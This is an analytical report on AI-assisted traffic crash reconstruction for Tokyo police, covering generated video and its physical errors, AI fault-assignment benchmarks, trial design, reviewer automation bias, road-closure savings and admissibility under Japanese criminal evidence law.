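Language models can also fill in single numbers. *Exploring the capabilities of LLMs in imputing missing industry-grade accident data* examines whether they can supply missing values, such as vehicle speeds, in accident databases that developers use to create test scenarios for automated driving. A plausible speed is enough for a test scenario, but not for a prosecutor, who needs to know how fast a particular car was going. Any filled-in value in a police file should therefore be labeled as one.

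### Generated video

A video generator produces pictures instead of paths. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until the frames resemble the training videos and match a text description or a starting image. The resulting video contains many details the user did not specify, such as the colour of a distant traffic light, the direction of a pedestrian's gaze or the brake lights in the earlier example. Nothing constrains a generated brake light the way the measured road on every side constrains an interpolated patch of asphalt.

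*Causal Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis* (2025) describes a generator built specifically for crashes. It produces videos from the driver's viewpoint, guided by a description of the cause and by data on where drivers look. Such a video would be circular as evidence, because if an officer enters that a car failed to give way, the generator should show that whether or not it happened.

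Generated diagrams have similar weaknesses. In *Automating crash diagram generation using vision-language models*, Lu, Zhen and Yang (2026) gave three AI models 79 police reports of crashes at a multilane roundabout in New York State, along with a picture of the roundabout. They asked the models to draw diagrams showing where the vehicles went and where they hit each other. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 6.29 out of 10. The version tested was from May 2024, so current models would probably do better.

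A person needs 15 to 30 minutes to draw one of these diagrams. The Tokyo system could save that time with ordinary drawing software, which puts the vehicles exactly at their calculated positions. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, had to instruct the models not to put cars on the central island.

### Checking momentum and energy

A generated crash can look right and still be physically impossible. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, tested for this with CrashTwin, a collection of about 25,000 crashes from a driving simulator and 12,000 from real videos. They kept most for training and used 344 in the main test. The video generators received the opening of each scene and a description of the impact, and had to continue the scene. Software then estimated the vehicles' speeds in the generated video for a quarter of a second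 before and after contact.

An object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. During an impact, the forces between the cars are usually much larger than the friction from the road, so their total momentum should hardly change. Their kinetic energy should fall, because bending metal absorbs some of it. CrashTwin checks both:

momentum error = |total momentum after − total momentum before| ÷ sum of the vehicles' momentum before

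energy gain = (energy after − energy before) ÷ energy before, or 0 if the energy fell

The first formula accounts for direction when adding up momentum, so the momentum of cars travelling in opposite directions partly cancels out. The sum underneath ignores direction. A separate check tests whether the vehicles' rotation makes sense.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits an identical stationary car at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), and a video shows both leaving in the same direction at 9 metres per second.

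| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1,500 × 13.9 = 20,850 kg·m/s | 2 × 1,500 × 9 = 27,000 kg·m/s | +29% |
| Kinetic energy | ½ × 1,500 × 13.9² ≈ 145,000 J | 2 × ½ × 1,500 × 9² = 121,500 J | −16% |

The energy falls, so the video passes that check, but the momentum grows by about 29%. Two real cars moving off together would be travelling at 25 km/h, not 32. Few viewers would notice the difference, but an investigator who trusted the video and worked backwards would conclude that the first car had been travelling at 65 km/h instead of 50.

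Lower scores are better in the table below. Frame mismatch measures how poorly each frame matches the next, which is a rough guide to how smooth the video looks.

| Source of the video | Frame mismatch | Momentum error | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference crashes, real and simulated | 0.008 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.012 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Google Veo 3.1 | 0.010 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
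| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.015 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Seedance V1 Pro | 0.017 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.023 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Veo, Hailuo and Seedance were tested on a smaller set of 116 crashes because of cost and usage limits. Veo's videos were almost as smooth as the reference crashes, but their momentum error was two and a half times as high. In one, two vehicles nearly stopped at the impact and then sped up again. In a Hailuo video, a truck suddenly lined up with the car it had hit, and its sideways momentum vanished. In a Seedance video, a police car reversed its spin after contact.

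These examples support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that good-looking videos can hide serious physical errors. The averages are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a video automatically scores 1.0 on both measures if the software detects no contact. If two thirds of Veo's videos had no detected contact and the rest were as good as the reference crashes, its scores would be 0.77 and 0.75, the same as in the table. Many of the failures may therefore be videos with no collision rather than videos with a physically impossible one. Videos with no collision are still useless to an investigator, but the error is much easier to spot.

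The reference crashes should also score close to zero, but they don't, mostly because of the measuring software. Chen and colleagues found a momentum error of only 0.08 and no energy gain when they used exact data from the simulator, but the scores were 0.27 and 0.21 when the software measured the same crashes from video. The software's average error in vehicle speed was 4.09 metres per second, or 15 km/h. The worked example, with a momentum error of 0.29, would look no worse than an ordinary real crash.

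The software has to work with moving cameras whose positions and lenses are unknown, which is harder than measuring from a fixed, calibrated security camera. The MPD could therefore probably run a more sensitive momentum check on its own reconstructions. It would also need the vehicles' actual masses, including passengers and cargo.

When Chen and colleagues gave a smaller Cosmos model extra training on their crash videos, the appearance of its generated crashes improved more than their physics. Its frame mismatch fell from 0.024 to 0.009, close to the reference level, but its momentum error fell only from 0.89 to 0.65, still twice the reference level. As generators improve, their errors may therefore become harder to notice while they are still common.

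Even a video that passes every physical check may show the wrong crash. All three ways of braking behind the van obey the laws of motion. Physical checks also can't establish whether the traffic light was red or catch a false brake light, which changes neither momentum nor energy.

### The view from the driver's seat

Software shows the crash "through the eyes of a nearby driver or pedestrian", as DeGeurin puts it, by placing a virtual camera where the person's eyes probably were and drawing the 3D scene from there. This reliably shows what was in the line of sight, as long as everything in the scene is in the right place.

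A small error in position could make an avoidable crash look unavoidable in the simulation. For example, a pedestrian might walk out from in front of a parked van at 1.4 metres per second. If the model places the van half a metre too far into the road, the pedestrian appears about 0.36 seconds too late. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time, or slows by 9 km/h if the driver brakes hard.

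The car also blocks part of the driver's view. A windscreen pillar 10 centimetres wide and 70 centimetres from the driver's eyes hides a strip nearly 3 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres when seen from a single point. Because a driver has two eyes, about 6.5 centimetres apart, the strip hidden from both is only about 1.1 metres wide, which is still enough to hide a pedestrian. A virtual camera with one viewpoint would exaggerate this blind spot, and a simulation without the pillar would omit it. The driver may also have leaned forward, which would have shifted the blind spot.

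Reconstructing a crash at night requires more assumptions, because a mapping vehicle normally records the street by day and someone has to decide how dark to make it. The brightness of the screen also affects how visible a pedestrian in a dark coat appears. A test at the scene under similar lighting would be a better guide, but it would mean closing the road again.

The simulation does not show what the driver noticed. People see fine detail only in the middle two degrees or so of their view, an area about 70 centimetres wide at a distance of 20 metres. The simulated picture is sharp everywhere, and a prosecutor or judge who watches it already knows where the pedestrian will appear. The driver may have been checking a mirror. The gaze data used to train video generators can show only where drivers tend to look in general.

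Brake data from an EDR can narrow down when the driver reacted. But if the driver never braked, the data does not show whether they failed to see the pedestrian or saw the pedestrian and froze. The picture from the driver's seat should therefore be labelled something like "what was visible from this position", not "what the driver saw".

### From motion to blame

Researchers at Hasselt University in Belgium want AI to interpret crashes as well as reconstruct them. *Leveraging Generative AI for Integrated Traffic Accident Scene Analysis and Reconstruction* describes their plan to collect data from organisations such as the police and insurers, use it to adapt open-source language models that can also process images, and build a tool for authorities and insurance companies.

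The UHasselt project runs from June 2025 to the end of June 2028. Its description contains plans but no results, and Tokyo's system is due to be fully operational five months before the project ends. UHasselt lists subjectivity among the weaknesses of traditional analysis, but a model trained on police and insurance files will also learn the judgements in them.

A reconstruction might show that a car entered a junction at 40 km/h while a cyclist was crossing. To decide who was to blame, someone also has to know who had priority and what each person could reasonably have done. *CADD* (2025), which presents a Chinese dataset, distinguishes what happened from who is legally at fault and under which statute.

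*AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), short for "Artificial Intelligence Traffic Police", adapts an AI model that can interpret video to try to assign responsibility for accidents. The model first determines whether there was an accident, then identifies its type, time, location and likely cause. Finally, it retrieves traffic rules that seem relevant and uses them to decide who was responsible.

The model can give only three answers: one party is mainly responsible, two parties share responsibility equally, or there was no accident. The researchers used the first label when one party's share of the fault was above 70%, and the second when each party's share was roughly 50 to 60%. Two parties cannot both have 60% of the fault, and a 65 to 35 split fits neither label.

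AITP chose the right answer for 72% of the accident videos and 81% of the videos without an accident. The model it was based on got only 19% of the accident videos right, mostly because it did not detect the accident. AITP often makes the opposite mistake and treats a near miss as a collision. Zhou and Zhang consider this acceptable because missing a real accident is usually worse. That makes sense for a program that monitors traffic, but crash investigators already know there was an accident, so a program that detects contact where there was none is more worrying for them.

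Retrieving the traffic rules made little difference, raising accuracy on accident videos from 72.2% to 72.7%. In one example, the original model and AITP both assigned the main responsibility to the pedestrian, but AITP also cited an article of the traffic regulations. The citation makes the answer easier to check, but it also makes the same answer look more authoritative.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. For *CAViAR*, Garg, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,249 dashcam videos and had people label who appeared to be at fault and the kind of rule broken. The AI models they tested recognised the lighting well but were much worse at identifying the type of accident and the party responsible. *CAViAR Asks Whether AI Can Tell Who Caused an Automotive Collision* (2026), an article by the researchers' employer, NEC Labs America, concludes that current software cannot reliably determine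 fault. Even the correct labels show only apparent fault, because the researchers based them on what a camera can see and not on any country's traffic law.

In *CrashSight*, Gan, Ma and colleagues used 250 videos from fixed roadside cameras, which are closer to what the MPD would have than dashcam videos are. An AI model first described each crash, and nearly 90% of its descriptions needed substantial corrections. The model often got the direction a vehicle came from or the lane it was in wrong, and either can decide who had priority.

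Several models then answered multiple-choice questions about the crashes. The best model answered 84% of the questions about fault correctly, compared with 95% for human experts. But it answered only 63% correctly when asked about the vehicles and people involved, so some of its correct answers about fault may have come from ruling out unlikely options. It also received only four frames from each video, which could easily miss the moment of impact.

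Gan and colleagues also included questions that the footage could not answer, such as whether the driver was using a phone or how much alcohol they had drunk. Before extra training, the models scored between 19% and 82% on these and other trick questions. Afterward, the best model scored 98%, about the same as the experts. This is encouraging, but the training questions may also have taught the model that "cannot be determined" is usually correct when it appears among the options. An investigator can also check phone records or order a blood test when the footage does not show the answer.

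## Testing the system before police rely on it

The MPD plans seven months of tests between June 2027 and January 2028 but has not published a protocol. The ways these methods fail suggest what a good trial would need. This is an outside analysis, and the police may plan something quite different.

### Staged runs and real crashes

Only staged runs provide ground truth, a correct value known independently of the system. Drivers would pass ordinary security cameras on a closed road while a separate instrument recorded their speeds, which the system's operators would not know. The speeds should vary widely so that nobody can guess them, and the vehicles should include *kei* cars, lorries and bicycles. Some drivers should brake or swerve in view of the camera, because automatic tracking is weakest during those movements.

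The cameras should be models that Tokyo's shops and car parks already use, on their normal settings. Iuliani and colleagues did much the same with three digital and three analogue cameras.

Many crashes happen in the dark or in rain. Quiroga, Starek and colleagues (2021), in *Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Crash Reconstructions during Suboptimal Conditions*, tested drones for such conditions in Texas. They searched the state's records for links between crashes and the environment, simulated the effects of wind and poor light, and then ran seven field tests. One was at a real crash scene, and the others used simulated scenes or crash tests. The MPD could also use its own records to choose test conditions. If 40% of its fatal crashes happened at night but only 5% of the test runs did, the average error in testing would understate the error police should expect in real cases.

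Technicians can test whether the system invents details by hiding part of a recording from it. They can take a clear recording of a staged run, black out the second in which the driver braked, and give the system the rest. The hidden footage shows what actually happened. The system should leave the gap empty or show a range of possible motions. If it shows the car with its brake lights on, it has invented that detail, even if the real lights were on. In some runs, the car should also pass behind a real van, since software may treat a black rectangle differently from an ordinary obstacle.

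Staged runs are tidier than real crashes, so the trial also needs two teams to examine the same real crashes. One team would carry out the usual on-site inspection and the other would use the new system, and neither would see the other's result before submitting its own.

Neither team would know the true speed. If each method is typically off by 3 km/h and the errors are independent, the two results will typically differ by √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 km/h. A difference of 4 km/h would be normal, but with a difference of 15 km/h, at least one team probably made a mistake. An EDR record might show which. Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence if both took the speed from the same video, because both could have misread its frame rate.

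### What to record

An average error is not enough to judge the system by. Suppose two systems each receive 100 staged runs and give a 95% uncertainty range with every speed:

| Invented result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an answer | 100 | 80 |
| Average error | 2.0 km/h | 2.5 km/h |
| Largest error | 34 km/h | 7 km/h |
| True speed inside the stated range | 88 of 100 | 77 of 80 |

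System A has the lower average error but is much more dangerous in a criminal case, because one of its speeds was off by 34 km/h and its ranges are too narrow. The ranges should contain the true speed 95% of the time, but they did so only 88 times out of 100. If the 95% figure were correct, a result that poor would occur less than 1% of the time. System B's ranges contained the true speed 96% of the time.

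The police should also record how wide the ranges are, because a range as wide as 50 ± 50 km/h would be useless even if it always included the true speed.

System B gave no answer in 20 runs. That is a strength if the footage was too poor to measure, but if all 20 runs were at night, the system works only by day. The trial should therefore count unanswered runs separately for each condition and include them in the total. The accuracy figure from Iuliani and colleagues, for example, leaves out 53 of their 322 videos.

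### How many tests are enough

The MPD would have to define a serious error before the trial begins. The definition could include any speed that is wrong by more than 10 km/h, any track that follows the wrong vehicle and any unlabelled detail that no record supports. If the police chose the limit for a serious error after seeing the results, they could set it just above the worst result.

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

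p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the system makes no serious errors in 60 tests, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%, or one case in 20. If it makes none in 300 tests, that upper limit falls to about 1%. One serious error in those 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. If just 30 of the 300 runs took place on wet roads at night and the system made no errors in them, its error rate in such conditions could still be nearly 10%.

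The tests also have to be independent. Twenty cameras filming 15 passes by one car would produce 300 videos, but an error in the software's estimate of that car's wheelbase would affect all of them, so the trial would have a sample of only one car for errors of this type.

Testers could complete 300 staged runs within a few weeks. The MPD probably could not test 300 real crashes in seven months, because it would have to find that many serious cases with usable footage and examine each one twice. The trial could therefore give a fairly firm limit for speed errors on a test road, but a much looser one for errors in whole reconstructions.

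### A framework for forensic scene models

In November 2026, researchers at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen proposed a way to assess scene-reconstruction models. *A forensic evaluation framework for egocentric foundation models* (Onwubiko, Bano and Moreno-García, 2026) covers how well a model reconstructs a room, how well it recognises objects, how fast it runs and whether the result suits forensic work. "Egocentric" means that the recording comes from a camera that someone is wearing, and a foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can use for many tasks.

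The researchers tried the framework on EFM3D, a model from Meta that predicts surfaces and objects from recordings made with camera glasses. Someone wearing the glasses walked through four staged crime scenes in furnished rooms, recording for just over nine minutes in total. They then rated how suitable the model was for forensic use on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Rating | Basis for the rating |
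|---|---|---|
| Room geometry | Supported | A recognisable model of every room |
| Location of furniture | Supported | The model predicted common furniture in every room |
| Spatial relationships | Supported | Surfaces and objects appear in one model |
| Context of the scene | Partially supported | Broad indoor context, with limitations |
| Small evidence | Limited | Weak or inconsistent on inspection |
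| Bloodstains | Not supported | The model has no such category |
| Fingerprints | Not supported | The model has no such category |

EFM3D made 39,529 object predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, but only a third of the video frames had any predictions. Its room models averaged 12,668 surface points, while a single laser scan in the Lausanne study captured 42.8 million points. A model that coarse would probably not show the faint beginning of a skid mark. Onwubiko and colleagues recommend using such models to give investigators an overview, and using photographs and laser scans for the details.

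Nobody had independently measured the rooms or labelled the objects, so the study had no ground truth from which to calculate error, and the researchers present their counts only as descriptions of the output. A single assessor gave the ratings. The furniture rating was based on the model predicting furniture in every room, so a model that put each chair in the wrong place might have received the same rating. Anyone could have determined the last two ratings by reading the list of categories, without running an experiment.

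The framework is therefore a poor template for measuring accuracy, but the MPD could usefully copy its separate ratings. With a single score, an excellent model of the kerbs could offset a bad record of tyre marks. A version for crashes might have at least two assessors separately rate road geometry, vehicle positions, speed, tyre marks, debris, traffic signals and brake lights, each against ground truth.

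### Records that expose fabrication

Onwubiko and colleagues left out the chain of custody, the origin of evidence and whether a result can be repeated. Police need all three so that someone outside the original team can trace each element back to its source.

The reconstruction's data should label each element as measured, inferred or generated, so that the labels remain when an officer exports a picture for the inspection report. An officer should be able to click on a brake light to see the camera frame that shows it, or on a speed to see the two positions, the time between them and the assumptions used to calculate it. The safest default is to label any element without a source as generated.

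The police also need to preserve the original recordings and work on copies. For each original, they can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one pixel. A defence expert can then confirm that the file is the one the police collected and look for the brake lights in the original frames.

A log should record the software version, the AI model, the settings, the points the operator clicked and every manual correction. Without this log, if an update between the investigation and the trial changed an estimated speed from 58 to 62 km/h, nobody could explain why. The MPD should keep old versions working and repeat the staged tests after each update, because results from one version may not apply to the next.

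Running the same case several times can expose some details that come from the model rather than the evidence. A distance calculated from geometry should be the same every time, but a generative model that starts from random noise might show the brake lights on in seven runs out of ten. Consistent results are less informative, since a misread frame rate produces the same wrong speed in every run. The momentum and energy check could catch some impossible collisions, but it would miss the frame-rate error if all the speeds were wrong by the same factor.

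A second analyst could find the frame rate error by starting again from the original recording, without seeing the first result. The US state of Indiana has tried a form of central checking. According to *Assessment of Indiana Unmanned Aerial System Crash Scene Mapping Program* (2022), a centre at Purdue University processed drone photographs of 252 crash scenes for 35 agencies. The centre compared distances in the finished maps with officers' measurements on the ground, and more than 85% of the differences were within 3 centimetres.

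The centre contacted the agency about any large difference. In most of these cases the officers had measured the distance on the ground incorrectly, so checking the software also caught human mistakes. It could not catch them at scenes where officers had measured only one distance, because the software used that distance to set the scale.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A second analyst who sees the system's answer first may simply approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Evidence for this bias comes from aviation, medical diagnosis and other fields.

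*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy items, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Professional training may explain the difference, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. A background in AI had no clear effect, so teaching police officers how the software works may not stop them from following wrong advice.

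Suppose the Tokyo system makes a serious error in 5% of cases. If reviewers accept 8.3% of those errors, about one case in 240 will contain an error that nobody catches. If they accept 18.2%, about one in 110 will. Both acceptance rates are probably too low for crash reconstruction, because the experiment used easy items and a smooth track that follows the wrong car is hard to spot.

In another experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An officer who has to open another program and find the right frame will check less often than one who can see the wheel positions drawn on the original video.

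Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations from AI can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph about why the system put the car's speed at 58 km/h could therefore make police rely on it too much, while the two marked frames would help prevent this. The same review reports that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its answer.

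To test for automation bias in Tokyo, organisers could ask officers to estimate a speed or identify a vehicle themselves, then show them the system's output, which would be deliberately wrong in some cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a suitable measure from earlier research, which is how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong output. Counting only these reversals would separate mistakes caused by the system from those officers would have made anyway.

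The test has a flaw, however, because making officers commit to an answer first reduces the bias it is meant to measure. If they see the system's result straight away in everyday work, they will probably follow its errors more often than in the trial. The MPD could require officers to answer first in regular use too, or it could show a second trial group the output first and compare the two groups. It should also include deliberate omissions in the test, such as a second vehicle that the system fails to show, since reviewers can overlook what the software has not flagged.

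### How much closure time the system could save

Police forces elsewhere have measured the time saved by drones and laser scanners. Both methods differ from Tokyo's plan but share its aim of measuring the accident scene on a screen instead of on the road.

The Department for Transport's *Government awards police forces £2.7 million to tackle motorway closures* (2011) reports that laser scanning saved an average of 39 minutes per incident, a figure England's Highways Agency drew from trials by London's Metropolitan Police Service and Humberside Police. The National Institute of Justice's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Can Support Law Enforcement in Crash Scene Reconstruction* (2018) gives a similar figure of 35 to 45 minutes from an American test with drones at a mock crash scene.

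Police forces themselves report larger savings. *Scanner reduces road closure times* (Jacques, 2011) reports that scanners shortened closures at London's most serious collisions by an average of an hour and a half. The Washington State Patrol reported that drones saved 162.5 hours of closure in 91 criminal investigations in 2018, a 77% reduction. Those figures, which appear in the Federal Highway Administration's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Traffic Incident Management*, imply that the average closure fell from about 2 hours 19 minutes to 32 minutes. The earlier average is close to Tokyo's two to three hours, but the figures come from the patrol's own presentation, which does not explain how it estimated how long closures would have lasted without drones.

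*Operational Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Crash Scene Reconstruction* (2017), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, examined real crashes in Illinois, where full road closures averaged 2 hours 36 minutes. Drones spent an average of 24 minutes in the air, while a robotic total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances, needed 1 hour 19 minutes. But in 12 responses, crash investigators who had used drones reported no change in closure time nine times, a shorter closure twice and a longer one once.

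The drones saved little because officers generally used them to take extra photographs and still measured the scene with the total station. The drone team also took an average of 1 hour 32 minutes to arrive and could not fly in the dark. Tokyo would face the same problem if officers kept doing full inspections as a precaution or had to wait for a mapping vehicle.

Applied to Tokyo's current closures, the foreign results would give very different savings:

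| Result elsewhere | A two-hour closure becomes | A three-hour closure becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No change, as in most of the Illinois responses | 2 h | 3 h |
| 39 minutes less, as in the English trials | 1 h 21 min | 2 h 21 min |
| 90 minutes less, as London's police reported | 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| 77% less, as Washington's police reported | 28 min | 41 min |

Measurement is only one reason for closing a road. In the Indiana programme, a drone mapped a crash between two lorries in eight minutes, but the motorway stayed closed for nearly five hours while crews recovered the vehicles and cleaned up. Faster measurement would hardly have shortened the closure.

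Tokyo may be able to shorten road closures more when officers return to a scene later, as they apparently did in Adachi Ward. By then nobody has to rescue the injured or tow vehicles away, so positioning and measuring probably take up most of the closure. If the 3D model and the footage were good enough, the police could skip the return visit. For the first visit, it is more cautious to assume a saving close to the 39 minutes found in England.

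### Staff hours on the road and at the desk

A three-hour inspection by 20 people takes 60 staff hours. The new system would reduce the time on the road but add desk work. If a technician spends six hours preparing the road model and calibrating the cameras, an analyst spends eight hours on the reconstruction, and a second analyst spends eight hours repeating it, that adds 22 staff hours per case.

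| Closure with the new system | Staff hours on the road | Added desk hours | Total | Saving compared with 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 21 min | 47 | 22 | 69 | −9 |
| 1 h 30 min | 30 | 22 | 52 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 22 | 22 | 38 |

With these assumptions, the system would have to shorten the closure by more than 66 minutes to save any staff time. A smaller inspection, with ten people working for two hours, uses only 20 staff hours, so 22 hours of desk work would exceed that even if the road never closed.

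Dropping the second analyst would cut desk time to 14 hours and greatly increase the savings, but it would also remove the safeguard most likely to catch a misread frame rate. The police might do better to use the system only when it replaces a large inspection.

The actual desk work could be lower, because the present method also requires officers to draw diagrams and write reports. Jacques reports that London's investigators needed about two hours to produce a basic paper plan before they had scanners. But crash investigators in Illinois did not expect desk work to shrink as much as road work. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory asked them to imagine that drones faced no practical obstacles. They expected to spend less time collecting data in 38 of 41 cases, but less time analysing it in only 18.

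Staff hours also don't measure the benefits of a shorter closure, which reduces congestion and the time officers spend near traffic. So the MPD could reasonably accept nine extra staff hours to reopen a busy road 39 minutes earlier.

The police cannot measure these savings directly in the trial if two teams examine every crash, because the road will stay closed for the full inspection. They could instead record when the team using the new system had everything it needed from the scene, and log all its desk hours, including time spent on failed attempts and the second analysis. After the accuracy tests, they could randomly assign suitable crashes to the old or new method and compare how long the roads stayed closed.

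## How a reconstruction becomes evidence in a Japanese criminal case

If a crash leads to a prosecution, the reconstruction has to satisfy the evidence rules in Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure, which lawmakers wrote in 1948 for paper documents and human witnesses. The rules let judges decide how much weight to give evidence but limit which documents they may consider.

The police send the evidence to a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges, chooses which evidence to present and tells the court what each item is meant to prove. The defence then states whether it consents to each document. If both sides consent, the court can admit the document without hearing from its author, as long as the circumstances in which it was made seem appropriate. An undisputed reconstruction could therefore become evidence without anyone explaining in court how the software works.

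Prosecutors sometimes merge several documents into one, which lets the trial concentrate on the points in dispute. *新プロシーディングス刑事裁判* (2026), a manual from Japan's judicial training institute, includes a sample arson case in which one report combines an inspection report, a property record and another investigation report. In a crash case, however, merging could easily remove the labels that separate measured elements from inferred ones.

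### The rule against hearsay

Article 320 of the Code generally bars documents from replacing testimony in court, because a lawyer can ask an officer how they measured a distance only if the officer testifies. Security camera footage is not a person's statement, so this rule should not exclude it, though the prosecutor must still show that it is genuine and relevant to the crash.

Two exceptions in Article 321 matter most for reconstructions. Paragraph 3 covers records of inspections by prosecutors, their assistants and judicial police officials, and paragraph 4 covers expert reports. Under both, the author has to testify in court that they prepared the document properly.

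Police carry out on-site inspections after crashes without compulsory powers, so it was once unclear whether paragraph 3 covered their inspection reports. In a 1960 traffic case, the Supreme Court of Japan held that it does, and that this does not violate the accused's constitutional right to examine witnesses. In 1961 it added that a court can admit such a report even if the defence objects, provided the report's author testifies.

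If the author does not testify and the defence does not consent, the report is inadmissible. In an undated ruling published by the Courts of Japan, a high court found that a trial court had wrongly used an inspection report in this situation. The judgment still stood because the trial court had inspected the scene and its findings almost matched the report. Judges could also check a 3D road model by visiting the scene, but they could not learn how fast a car had been going that way.

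The 1961 decision also covered explanations people give during an inspection. After a crash, for example, a driver may show officers where they first saw the pedestrian. The court treated such explanations as a means of carrying out the inspection, so the report can include them without the person's signature. The report can then prove that the spot was 22 metres from the point of impact, but not that the driver first saw the pedestrian there, because the court does not admit the explanation as evidence that what the driver said is true. The Supreme Court confirmed this approach in 1966.

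Software could blur that distinction. If an officer enters the spot the driver identified, the system may show the pedestrian coming into view exactly there, which would make the driver's explanation look like a result of the reconstruction.

### The 2005 decision on re-enactments

On 27 September 2005, the Supreme Court set stricter conditions for re-enactments in a case about groping on a train. The victim had shown what happened while sitting on a bench in a police station corridor, beside a policewoman who played the offender. Another officer took 12 photographs and added captions, and eight of the captions recorded the victim's account. The accused had separately re-enacted the events in an interview room, where police took ten photographs.

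The prosecutor offered the two reports as evidence of "the re-enactment", and the trial court admitted them in full under paragraph 3. The Supreme Court concluded that they were really offered to prove that the crime had happened as shown, because their main purpose was to clarify what the victim and the accused had said.

For that purpose, unless the defence consents, the captions and photographs must satisfy the rules for out-of-court statements as well as paragraph 3. If the person in the re-enactment is a witness, paragraph 1 of Article 321 applies. A statement recorded by the police is then admissible only if the witness cannot testify because of death, illness, disappearance or absence abroad, the statement is essential to the case, and it was made in especially trustworthy circumstances. The conditions for a statement to a prosecutor are somewhat looser. If the person is the accused,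 Article 322 applies, and an admission must be voluntary.

The court excluded both sets of recorded statements because nobody had signed them. Photographs need no signature, since a camera records mechanically, but they must meet the other conditions. The photographs of the accused met them because the re-enactment was voluntary, but those of the victim did not. The rest of the evidence was strong enough to support the conviction.

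In 2015 the Supreme Court found that a trial court had made the same mistake by admitting, under paragraph 3 alone, a report for which police had a victim and an eyewitness act out an incident.

Prosecutors can use re-enactment photographs in a more limited way. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed a prosecutor to show them to a victim in the witness box, because the victim had already described the events in detail and the photographs only made that testimony clearer. The trial court could attach them to the record but could rely on them only to the extent that the victim had adopted them in testimony.

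A prosecutor could probably show an eyewitness an overhead view of a crash on the same basis. If the animation included brake lights that the witness never mentioned, they would not become evidence this way. Showing the animation before the witness had described the crash would be much harder to justify, because it could shape what they remember.

### Which rules fit an AI reconstruction

No Japanese court appears to have decided how these rules apply to AI. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Japan* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's justice system, found no criminal cases on the admissibility of AI tools as of May 2026. The comparisons here are therefore an outside analysis, and a court could reach different conclusions.

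Measuring a lane in a point cloud is the same task officers now do with a tape measure, only on a screen, so this part of the reconstruction most closely resembles a record of inspection. But the officer may not know how the scan was made. If a private company mapped the street six months earlier, the officer can testify to the measurement but not to the condition of the scanner.

In a 2014 case discussed by Sekiguchi (2016), the Tokyo High Court applied paragraph 3 to photographic reports by customs officers, whom the paragraph does not mention. But those officers were public officials describing luggage and drugs they had examined themselves. The paragraph's wording fits an employee of a mapping company less well, so the prosecutor might have to call that employee as a witness or present the scan through an expert. Police officers could reduce the problem by measuring a few distances at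 the scene and testifying that the model matches their measurements.

Working out a camera's position or a car's speed is closer to expert analysis. Japanese courts have long used experts for this kind of question. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1960, the trial court had asked an expert to determine where a photograph was taken from. The Supreme Court accepted that experts may use necessary and suitable material not listed in the court's order, unless the order restricts them. By the same reasoning, an expert given only the crash video could probably also use a scan of the road.

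The expert does not have to be independent of the police. A high court ruling published by the Courts of Japan concerned a disputed report that an investigator had commissioned from a technician at Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD). The court held that paragraph 4 covers such reports as well as those by court-appointed experts. An MPD analyst could therefore present a speed estimate, although the defence could argue that it deserves less weight.

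The line between an inspection and an expert opinion is not always clear. *交通事故実況見分調書作成実務必携* (2023), a handbook on writing inspection reports, teaches ordinary officers to calculate speeds with high-school mathematics. In a case about a drawing attached to a police report on shoe prints, the Supreme Court distinguished mere opinion from inferences based on observed facts. However, the defence had consented to that report.

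An officer who calculates speed by dividing 20 metres by 1.2 seconds can explain every step in the witness box. If the officer used an AI tracker instead, they could explain which video they loaded, but probably not why the software placed the wheels where it did. The prosecutor would need an analyst who understands the method and its error rates to explain that.

The moving figures are the hardest part to classify because their movements can come from different sources. If an operator animates a pedestrian from an eyewitness's account, the result closely resembles the photographs in the police corridor, with a computer figure in place of the policewoman, so the 2005 decision should apply. If software calculates the movements from clear footage, they are closer to an expert's measurement.

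The 2005 decision excused the photographs only from needing a signature, because they were made mechanically. The other safeguards still applied to what the people in them were acting out. A prosecutor who argued that an animation needs fewer safeguards because a computer draws it mechanically would be stretching that decision too far, since an animation can accurately depict a mistaken account, just as a photograph can.

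If a generative model supplies the movement, it is not based on any witness's account. One could plausibly argue that the hearsay rule then does not apply, since software does not make statements in the legal sense. But it would be odd if the safeguards that apply to an eyewitness's memory did not apply to a movement the model invented.

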